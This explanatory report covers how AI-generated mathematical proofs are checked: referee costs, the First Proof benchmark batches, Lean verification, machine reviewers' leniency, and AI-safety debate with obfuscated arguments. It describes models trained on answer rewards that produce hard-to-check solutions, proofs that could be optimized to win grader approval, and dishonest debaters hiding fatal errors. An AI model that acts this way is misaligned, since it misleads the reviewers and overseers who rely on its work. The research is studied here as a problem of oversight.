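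For prose proofs, developers could use a machine reviewer, a language model that looks for errors in ordinary mathematical writing. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models grade proofs with planted errors in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*. People altered solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad to make 48 candidate proofs, each worth between 0 and 7 points. The study measured the models' agreement with expert grades on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

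Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.76. In the main comparison, every model scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. Someone checking a new theorem has neither aid. Of four models examined more closely with both aids, three graded too high by 1.3 to 2.3 points on average, and the fourth was slightly too harsh. Using an overgenerous grader as the reward would let many flawed proofs through.

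The study also included proofs that a language model had seeded with errors and then repeatedly revised in response to criticism. The machine reviewers graded these slightly more accurately than the proofs with human-planted errors, even though the revisions might be expected to make them especially deceptive. The revisions were meant to make each proof deserve a particular score, not to fool a grader, so the result doesn't show how misleading a proof could become if it were optimized directly for approval.

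Such proofs can also help to train stricter graders. Ospanov and colleagues found that training on them raised one model's agreement score from 0.36 to 0.47 when it had the reference solution and marking scheme, though the grader remained well below expert level. Kirchner's verifiers similarly became harder to fool by learning from wrong solutions.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model this way, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The decline was greatest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would have been most useful.

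## What checking costs compared with generating

The people who judged Kirchner's solutions had 45 seconds for each. A research-level proof can take an expert hours or days to check, and that time can now cost far more than producing the proof. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues report that their harness, the best performer in First Proof's second batch, cost about $350 a problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost about $12. The table combines the costs that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the number of answers that passed.

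| System | Total cost | Cost per problem | Answers that passed | Cost per passing answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | $117 | $12 | 5 | $23 |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | $3,186 | $354 | 6 | $531 |
| UCLA harness | $4,799 | $480 | 5 | $960 |
| Princeton harness | $1,014 | $101 | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil's cost per problem covers only the nine problems it answered.

Thirty referees met for two days to read the results, which makes at most 60 referee-days, assuming they did nothing else there. That is at most about 1.5 referee-days for each of the 39 answers, or 3.5 for each of the 17 that passed. Since two or three referees read each answer, a single report took at most half to three-quarters of a day on average. These figures leave out the editors' work and the quick opinions that the problem authors gave beforehand.

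At that pace, reading ChatGPT's answers would be cheaper than generating them only if a day of a referee's time cost less than $8. For ProofCouncil's answers, the break-even point is about $230 a day. If the referees spent only a third of the available time reading, the two figures rise to about $23 and $690. Checking therefore clearly costs more than generating for ChatGPT, but the comparison is closer for ProofCouncil.

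For the people who set the problems, writing a proof usually took longer than checking it. Those who set problem 5 had spent weeks on their proof, and those who set problem 6 made what they called a serious effort over four to five months. Sucharit Sarkar and his co-authors settled problem 7 within hours, but that was unusual. A day or two of checking adds little to weeks of writing, and few people will spend weeks on a proof they don't believe in. ChatGPT took about 39 minutes per problem on the nine problems with a recorded time, which is short enough that a user can ask for a proof without any reason to think one exists.

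### Why reading can cost more than writing

Checking a proof can take more work than generating it, although for some problems checking is the easier part. Finding the factors of 8051 takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8051 with one multiplication. A fully written formal proof is also easy to check, because software can go through it step by step without any new ideas.

In an extreme example from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the language model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line a second for eight hours a day. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean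 ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

A prose proof leaves out steps, so a checker has to reconstruct enough of the missing argument to judge whether it works. That means redoing some of the author's work, and the checker may have to do most of it if the author left out the hard step.

Checking citations also takes time. If a proof cites 20 results, and it takes 15 minutes to find each one and compare its conditions with how the proof uses it, the citations alone take five hours. An author who invents a citation avoids the work of finding a real one, while the reader spends time looking for a result that doesn't exist.

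Wrong proofs can be quicker or slower to check than correct ones. If a flaw is equally likely to be anywhere in the proof and readers recognise it on sight, they will read half the proof on average before stopping. But a gap isn't obvious on sight. Besides reading the answer, the referees of 8A spent a long time discussing whether they could prove the unsupported fact themselves. A reader who still has doubts at the end may have to check the whole proof again.

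This problem is older than language models. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, involved hundreds of pages of argument and extensive computer calculations. According to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for years and could not certify the whole proof. Now, producing a proof that is hard to check no longer requires years of a mathematician's work.

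### Referee time per correct result

The cost of finding a correct proof depends heavily on how many wrong ones come with it. Let s be the share of submissions that are correct, c the time it takes to check a correct one, and w the time it takes to check a wrong one. For every correct submission there are (1 − s)/s wrong ones, so the referee time per correct result is

c + w × (1 − s)/s.

If both kinds take the same time t, this simplifies to t/s. In the second batch, t was at most 1.54 days and s was 17/39, which gives the 3.5 days above.

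The table shows what happens as the share of correct submissions falls, assuming a correct proof takes 1.5 days to check. The three right-hand columns use different checking times for a wrong proof.

| Correct submissions | Wrong proofs take 0.75 days | Wrong proofs take 1.5 days | Wrong proofs take 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 days | 1.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 50% | 2.3 days | 3 days | 4.5 days |
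| 10% | 8.3 days | 15 days | 28.5 days |
| 1% | 76 days | 150 days | 299 days |

The time it takes to check wrong proofs hardly matters when most submissions are correct. When few are, referees spend nearly all their time on proofs they will reject. The formula also assumes that referees recognise every correct proof. If they wrongly reject one in ten correct proofs, the time per accepted result rises by a ninth.

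A system that costs more to run can therefore be cheaper per correct proof. If generating an answer costs g, checking it costs h, and a fraction s of answers are correct, each correct proof costs (g + h)/s. On the nine problems that ProofCouncil answered, it passed six and ChatGPT passed four. At their actual running costs, ProofCouncil's correct proofs are cheaper if checking an answer costs more than about $670, and a day and a half of an expert's time can easily cost that much. This threshold is rough because it depends on a difference of two problems, but it explains why someone might pay 30 times as much for a proof that is more likely to be right.

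ProofCouncil tries to reduce how much people have to read by having one model criticise another's proof before anyone sees it. But the critic accepted the unsound 8A and rejected every version of 3A, which the referees passed.

Schmitt and colleagues also ran ProofCouncil on 30 open problems submitted by mathematicians, at about $213 per attempted problem. They had received reviews of 21 outputs when they wrote their paper. Reviewers judged five to be complete solutions. Two others looked promising, but the reviewers had not finished verifying them. Eight contained useful partial progress, four contained no apparent errors but little progress, and two solved an easier version of the problem. No reviewer reported a false proof of the stated problem. That is still about four reviews for each confirmed solution, by people who had a reason to read the answers because they had asked for them.

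### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

First Proof chose how many answers its referees would have to read. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 had no such limit and consisted of 722 manuscripts covering 372 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt.

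Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of "3 hours" of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. At that price, the 372 results would have cost $37,000 to $372,000, not counting the failed attempts.

The formally verified manuscripts need less reading than the others, and Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) puts their number at about 300. This suggests that the 42% with a complete Lean proof is a share of the 722 manuscripts, since 42% of the 372 problems would be only 156. If each of the other 420 or so manuscripts took as long to check as an answer in First Proof's second batch, the work would take about 650 referee-days, or more than four working weeks for all thirty of First Proof's referees. This estimate could be much too low, because First Proof's answers were at most 12 pages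 long and the manuscripts may be longer. It could also be much too high, because some manuscripts may overlap heavily and the figure for the referees' time is itself an upper bound.

About a fifth of the results, 78 of the 372, are counterexamples, which can be quick to check. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1681 = 41 × 41, which disproves the claim that the formula always gives a prime. In research mathematics, though, showing that an object is a counterexample may itself take a long proof.

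The Lean proofs still need human readers, because someone has to judge whether each formal statement captures the intended problem, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research*. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements in the released proofs did so. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers had little besides the finished text.

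By the same date, OpenAI had withdrawn or repaired 17 proofs, or 2.4% of the manuscripts if each was a separate manuscript. That figure includes only the flaws found in four days.

The amount of reading a release creates also depends on which results are withheld. OpenAI published results for about 9% of the 4,000 problems. If the model had also turned its failures into confident manuscripts and OpenAI had released them all, readers would have faced roughly ten unsuccessful attempts for every success. By the formula above, each correct result would then have required about 11 times as much referee time as a single manuscript.

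Checking still lagged behind generating in late November. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes another proof that Alpöge posted that month with heavy help from AI. It concerns whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. The proof came with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when the *Notes* appeared, nobody had independently checked it and its numerical part was not yet public.

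### Rewarding systems for holding back

In First Proof's third batch, the organisers tried to reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach a referee. They introduced negative scores so that giving no answer would be better than giving a wrong one, and they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Thirty reviewers met on 8 and 9 October to grade five systems on ten new problems.

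In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues relay the results from the official report, which scored answers from −1 to 1, with zero for a missing answer. The base models come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

| System | Main base model | Problems solved (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
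| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege submitted nothing on five problems. If its answers to those would all have been wrong, abstaining cut the number of answers that referees had to read per correct one from 3.3 to 1.7. Referees still had to read fewer answers per correct one from GPT-6 Astra (1.4) and ProofCouncil (1.1), because those two solved more problems.

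In a simplified version of the scoring, a correct proof earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and no answer earns zero. If a system estimates a probability p that its proof is correct, its expected score for submitting it is p − L(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the system should submit any proof that is more likely right than wrong. For it to withhold every proof with an estimated probability below 90%, the penalty would have to be 9 points.

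So a penalty of 1 point discourages long shots but still lets through proofs that are wrong almost half the time. The penalty works only if the system can estimate its chances of being right and its designers make it act on that estimate. Every answer Humanize submitted contained major errors, according to First Proof, and the run cost about $2,000. Even a large penalty gives a system no reason to withhold a flawed proof that it has judged sound.

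Generating proofs had also become cheaper since June. The GPT-6 Astra run cost $36, or $3.60 a problem, compared with $12 for its predecessor, and ProofCouncil's bill fell to $1,888. (ProofCouncil solved three more problems than the six it passed in the second batch, although First Proof announced a gain of two.) The number of referees and the length of their meeting stayed the same. With these figures, ProofCouncil becomes the cheaper source of correct proofs once checking an answer costs about $645, close to the threshold from the second batch.

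The answers were also still hard to read in some respects. Reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition.

### Journals and the limits of attention

Journals can't control how many papers they receive. A journal that can referee 100 papers a month but receives 120 will have a backlog of 240 after a year. It can let the backlog grow, ask referees to read less carefully, or reject more papers before anyone reads them closely. To reject papers without a close reading, an editor needs a quick way to judge which ones are worth refereeing, and the quality of the writing may no longer be a useful guide when papers are machine-written.

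The pressure will also depend on who can afford the systems. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician at the Indian Institute of Science, predicted in The Indian Express that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model that works at the level of a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. The formula for referee time suggests that cheap access would do the most damage if it mainly attracted people who can't tell whether the proofs they submit are sound.

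Mathematicians have begun to discuss common rules, which can set expectations for how people release proofs but can't supply the referees to read them. An advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* on 29 September, a week before OpenAI released its manuscripts. Collas (2026) notes that mathematicians drew up another statement, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, in less than a year. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin finds many of the declaration's statements intelligent and unobjectionable but argues that it doesn't go far enough.

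The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think this shortage of readers will limit what AI companies can do to mathematics. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which people read it, discuss it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) they apply this idea to machine-written proofs. Human attention is finite, so the community still decides which results to study. Such a proof becomes mathematics only after people have criticised it, removed its "mechanical bloat" and worked out what it means. They expect most machine output to end up as "vast mountains of unread artifacts", though they don't want to ban Lean-verified proofs.

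The argument is stronger about understanding than about correctness. If a formal statement expresses the intended claim, a Lean proof can establish it without anyone reading the proof, and other mathematicians can build on the result. An unread prose proof is more troublesome because someone may cite it just because it looks right and saves a week of work. A false lemma can then spread without the attention that DeMillo and Lipton rely on.

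Other mathematicians see the new results as a help. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, before OpenAI's October release, a reporter for Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, at least in the near future, and a fair number had already found it useful in limited ways. Checking is also much easier for a mathematician who asks for a lemma and tests it in a project they know well than for a referee who receives a stranger's finished paper, because the mathematician does part of the checking while using the lemma.

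Terence Tao was less positive in a lecture at Caltech three days after the October release. According to The Indian Express, he called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" harmful to the long-term health of mathematics. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) recounts that he has also described a mismatch between how fast people can generate, verify and digest proofs. The proposal assumes that generating and verifying proofs will keep getting easier. It envisages AI agents maintaining libraries of formal proofs, which would handle much of the checking but grow faster than anyone could read them. It therefore gives papers and summaries written for people as much weight as the formal library, and leaves open in what sense mathematicians know a result that none of them has read.

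## What proof assistants and machine reviewers leave to the human reader

Software can take over part of a referee's work. A proof assistant is far more reliable than a machine reviewer, but someone first has to write the proof in a form it can check, and a person still has to confirm that the proof establishes the intended result.

### How Lean checks a step

Lean turns a proof into a detailed record of every inference. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks that each inference follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. Authors usually write Lean proofs with automated commands that fill in routine steps. A bug in one of those commands can't get a false step accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the command produces.

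Suppose a proof uses an earlier result that P implies Q. Lean's kernel accepts Q from that result only if the proof also supplies P, either exactly as stated or in a form that Lean can reduce to it by computation. If the proof supplies something slightly weaker, the check fails. Answer 5C in First Proof's second batch would have failed this check, because it used a theorem that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. Answer 4C relied on a theorem that doesn't exist. To cite a theorem in Lean, an author has to name one that Lean already has, with its exact conditions, so an invented citation produces an error.

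Fluent writing can't make a bad step pass, because the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on comments, theorem names or how well the author explains the idea. The kernel is still software, and Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so people can run a proof through more than one. The same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

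### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement says what its author meant. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In other words, above every number n there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Someone might write this in Lean as follows:

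```
theorem twin_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

This means that for every natural number n there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime. No natural number is less than 0, so choosing p = 0 makes the condition "p > n" false and the "if" statement automatically true. The one-line proof doesn't involve primes. Replacing the arrow with ∧ ("and") gives the intended statement, and then p = 0 no longer works. A reader who trusted the name "twin_primes" would miss the mistake.

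A statement can also look right while a definition behind it is wrong. In *MENTA v6*, a post on a forum for Lean users, González (2025) announced a full formalization of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, "verified without sorry" ("sorry" marks a missing proof in Lean). Another user pointed to a line in the code that labels the zeta function, the subject of the hypothesis, a stub, or placeholder. Proving a theorem about a placeholder need not establish anything about the real function. In an extreme case, if someone defined the zeta function to equal 1 everywhere, it would have no zeros, so any claim about where all its zeros lie would be true.

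Finally, a person has to check which axioms the proof uses. Lean lets authors add their own, so someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line, and Lean would report no error. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Mathematicians normally expect only Lean's three standard ones, and any other axiom needs an explanation.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 shows how much these checks can reduce a reader's work. The hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood "trivial" ones, has real part 1/2. Nobody can read the proof's 17 million lines, but the statement it proves is short.

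According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the communities around Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed that this statement is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Under that definition, if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes the negative even numbers because they are the trivial zeros. It also excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and Mathlib therefore assigns one.

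People wrote the formal statement long before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced the statement. The same project proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, a known result, which is some evidence that its definitions are correct.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a record of his checks. He found that all 175,187 files compile and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that he also tested whether he could use the proof to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. A formal statement that was accidentally too weak would probably fail this test. According to the report, one independent checker took about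 28 minutes to run and another took just over three.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they guarded against faults in the checking. They used several checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy, because Lean source files can contain code that runs during compilation. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

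Very little doubt therefore remains that the proof is correct, but people can know a proof is correct without understanding it. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes Daniel Litt as calling the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and adding that no human understands it yet. Alpöge says he doesn't understand all of its arguments either. Rubinstein has released a draft explanation of the methods for other mathematicians.

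Readers also need to check exactly what the theorems cover. The proof includes a generalized form of the hypothesis for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing does not suggest that anyone has found a fault.

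### How machine reviewers check prose

More than half of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October had no Lean proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* notes that formal libraries lack much of modern mathematics and that formalizing research can take experts months or years, even with help from AI. That estimate may be going out of date, since Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude for only about six weeks. For now, though, anyone who wants software to check a typical research proof has to use a language model that reads prose, which can be wrong.

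Researchers have tried to make these models more reliable by changing their task. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, a model splits the proof into steps and tries to write each one out in detail. It lists what each step takes from the proof, what it takes from the literature and which basic rules it uses. Each result from the literature needs either a proof or a precise source. The model can mark a step as flawed only if it identifies a specific fault, which it must then re-examine. The system accepts the proof once it has verified every step, and rejects it if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

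The study tested this on 21 machine-written proofs of problems from First Proof's February round, 11 of them valid and 10 invalid. The system rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted eight valid ones. A simpler version, in which the same model judged the proof one sentence at a time, rejected nine invalid proofs and accepted nine valid ones. Both judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly.

The three valid proofs that the system rejected relied on conventions that experts in the area take for granted. One proof divides by certain matrix entries that the stated conditions allow to be zero but an expert would assume are positive. Mathematicians disagree in a similar way over how much a proof may leave unsaid. The sample is also too small for much confidence. A reviewer that wrongly accepted a quarter of invalid proofs would still reject ten out of ten about 6% of the time.

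The models may also have seen the answers online. The study discarded runs whose logs showed contact with First Proof material. But another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly judged all 21 proofs when given a one-line request to look for flaws, and the study suggests that First Proof material may have influenced that model's training.

In *Pseudo-Formalization*, a model rewrites the proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct. In another call, the model decides which of the reported problems matter.

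In one example, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma misuses this result to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The two passages are far apart in the original proof, but the module for the lemma puts the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, which makes the mismatch easier to see. However, a model that repairs the proof during translation without noting the change will hide the error, so an optional step compares the translation with the original.

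To test the method on real refereeing, they built a benchmark from the referee reports on First Proof's second batch. They kept 16 answers on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct, with 24 distinct errors in total. In a single run, the method found 66% of the errors, about three more than the 54% found by a model that read the original proof as a whole. About a quarter of the problems each method reported did not match anything the referees had found. Three correct proofs are too few to show much about how often the method rejects correct proofs.

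The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged. They tested both methods on these papers using a smaller model, and both missed roughly 40% of the errors even after eight runs. These results are not directly comparable to those from the First Proof test, which used a stronger model and required it to explain each error, not just locate it.

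### More reviews, more objections

Another way to catch more errors is to review the same proof several times and reject it if any review finds a fault. Suppose each review has a 30% chance of catching the error in a wrong proof, and reviews are independent. Five reviews will catch it about 83% of the time. A majority vote among the five would catch it only about 16% of the time, because most reviews miss it. But if each review has a 2% chance of finding a false fault in a correct proof, five reviews will reject about 10% of correct proofs.

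Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*. Their best version reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 solutions to Olympiad-level problems, this method raised the share of wrong proofs that GPT-5-mini caught from about 66% (implied by the reported overall scores) with a single review to 81.6%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

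*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* separates finding possible errors from deciding whether they are real. One model, the proposer, reads the whole proof and then focuses on smaller and smaller parts, listing anything that might be wrong. Another, the validator, receives the full proof with one suspected error at a time and classifies the error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. In the main experiments, it judged each suspected error 16 times, and the share of "serious" verdicts became that error's score. The system rejects the proof if the highest score passes a chosen threshold.

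Raising the threshold protects correct proofs but lets more wrong ones through. The table shows this trade in the three studies.

| Method and model | Proofs tested | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence, Codex 5.4 | 21 from First Proof | 10% | 18% |
| Detailed check of each step, Codex 5.4 | The same 21 | 0% | 27% |
| One review, GPT-5-mini | 1,000 Olympiad-level | about 34% | 8% |
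| Reject after any objection, GPT-5-mini | The same 1,000 | 18% | 15% |
| Proposed errors, gpt-oss-120b, strict limit | First Proof set | 50% | 0% |
| Proposed errors, gpt-oss-120b, middle limit | The same set | 42% | at most 5% |
| Proposed errors, gpt-oss-120b, loose limit | The same set | 39% | at most 10% |

Only rows that use the same proofs are comparable. The results in the last three rows are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same proofs on which they measured the result. They used weak models to imitate cases where the mathematics is too hard for the reviewer.

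Whether it is worse to reject a correct proof or accept a flawed one depends on the purpose. Someone searching thousands of attempts for a rare solution to an open problem loses a great deal by rejecting the one correct proof, but accepting a flawed proof is worse for someone deciding whether to build on a lemma.

Even a poor filter can greatly reduce a referee's workload. Suppose one manuscript in ten is correct, so that a referee without a filter reads ten for each correct one. With false rejections limited to 5%, a filter based on repeated votes about the whole proof catches 36% of wrong First Proof answers and reduces the number to about seven. Checking proposed errors reduces it to five, and training the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors lowers it to about 4.6.

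When a model rejects a proof that human graders accepted, the graders are sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which three of the stronger models had rejected a proof that the dataset labelled correct, and concluded that in 27 the model had found a critical error or serious gap that the graders had missed. A much smaller model did so in only one of 20 cases, and 18 of its objections were nonsense. The errors that graders missed are direct evidence that people accept unsound machine-written proofs, and they make human labels an imperfect standard for measuring strong reviewers.

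### Where machine reviewers are fooled too

The same polished arguments that mislead people can also mislead a machine reviewer. In the study of 21 proofs, one of the invalid proofs passed all three simpler methods every time. The study attributes this to the proof's combination of rigorous-looking structure and mathematics that the model didn't know well. A reviewer who doesn't independently know a cited fact can judge little except whether it sounds right.

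*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) compared models' grades with experts' grades on 435 machine-written solutions to competition problems, each marked from 0 to 7. The best grader used OpenAI's o3 model with a reference solution and a marking scheme. When it gave too many points, it was typically because the solution followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though its central claims were false. The grader also tended to treat fatal errors as small gaps in justification.

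That grader was too harsh about as often as it was too generous. It was sometimes too harsh because it demanded unnecessary detail or penalized the same flaw twice. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the errors leaned further toward generosity. On poor proofs, which had earned 0 to 2 points, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points more without these aids than with them. A person reviewing a new theorem usually has neither aid, so the grader without them is the closer comparison.

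*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports similar leniency in university-level mathematics. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading more than 1,300 machine-written proofs, and seven models graded the same proofs. The most reliable model, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. The most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8%. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer's overall pass rate is a poor measure of its reliability. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%, because its two kinds of error largely cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and rejected 12.3% of those they had passed.

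The experts took off marks for missing assumptions, false premises and proofs of something irrelevant, while the models often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. One solution made its induction end by claiming that a graph was finite, which the problem did not say. Two of the models tended to give slightly better marks to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not. The correlations were about 0.16, so formatting explains only a small part of the leniency. Giving GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme barely changed how closely its grades matched the experts'.

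The evidence is mixed on whether models grade proofs from their own family too generously. Ma and colleagues found that two of three models overgraded their own solutions, by about 1 and 1.4 points. Gonzalez and colleagues found only negligible effects after adjusting for proof quality. Using a different model as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, but it offers no protection if both models accept the same false claim.

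### Judging a named error

A machine reviewer is most useful when its objections are specific. The reader can then check whether an objection is right and whether it matters, instead of searching the whole proof for an unknown error. In the earlier argument about primes of the form 4k + 1, a reader given the objection "line 3 fails for 9" only has to factor 9 to check it, while a reader without it has to examine every line to find the false claim about remainders.

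*One-Sided Verification* compared how well the same model judges whole proofs and single proposed errors. It measured the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On First Proof answers, this probability was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for single proposed errors. Neither figure measures how well people do, and the second leaves out the work of finding the errors, so it doesn't account for real flaws that the proposer missed.

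The method has also found errors that readers had missed. With stronger models, it reported nontrivial mistakes, which human experts confirmed, in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. The preprints' main conclusions held after revisions. The method also found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed in an earlier version of a paper on the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

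A machine reviewer's objections also take time to check, and some are wrong. A confidently written objection could persuade a tired reader to reject a sound proof, although none of these studies tested that. Even a correct objection can be hard to settle, as the referees of answer 8A found.

If the reviewer finds no errors, the reader learns much less. Suppose half of all proofs are correct, and a reviewer rejects 5% of the correct ones and 58% of the wrong ones, as in the middle setting for First Proof answers. A proof that passes then has about a 69% chance of being correct, so the reader still has to search it for errors without knowing where to look.

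## Arguments whose faulty step no one can find

A reader who doesn't know where to look for an error in a proof could have two AI systems argue about the proof. In *debate*, a method Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one system defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a human judge. The systems break the disputed claim into smaller claims, choose one to dispute, and repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. Whichever system is right about that last claim wins the debate. Developers can then train the systems on the results, in the hope that honesty is the best way to win.

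*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the example of one system writing a long piece of code and another reviewing it. The reviewer says that one function returns the wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

This works only if the reviewer can find the faulty step. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument, known or suspected to be wrong, in which no one can find the faulty step.

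### How a hidden error wins a debate

Researchers at OpenAI tested debate in 2019 with people in place of the AI systems. As Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup*, the questions were short, tricky physics problems. One expert defended the right answer and another defended a wrong one. A judge who found the question confusing had up to ten minutes to choose between the two answers. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time.

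At first, the dishonest debaters often won by dodging questions or shifting the meaning of a term. The researchers responded with stricter rules, including one that made debaters focus on a single claim in each round. But Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports that even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

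One of their questions was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and melts into that same weight of water. The exchange below is invented and much shorter than the arguments they published, but it uses the same tactic.

The dishonest debater says the level falls and gives two reasons. Below the waterline, the bubble disappears and the ice shrinks as it melts, which lowers the level by more than 3 millimetres. Above the waterline, the melting ice adds water, which raises the level by less than 3 millimetres. If both claims are true, the level must fall.

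The honest debater knows that the two effects cancel out, so the claims can't both be true. The second claim is false if each effect is 4 millimetres, and the first is false if each is 2 millimetres. Suppose the ice is so irregularly shaped that neither debater can work out how large the effects are, so the honest debater has to guess which claim to challenge, and picks the first.

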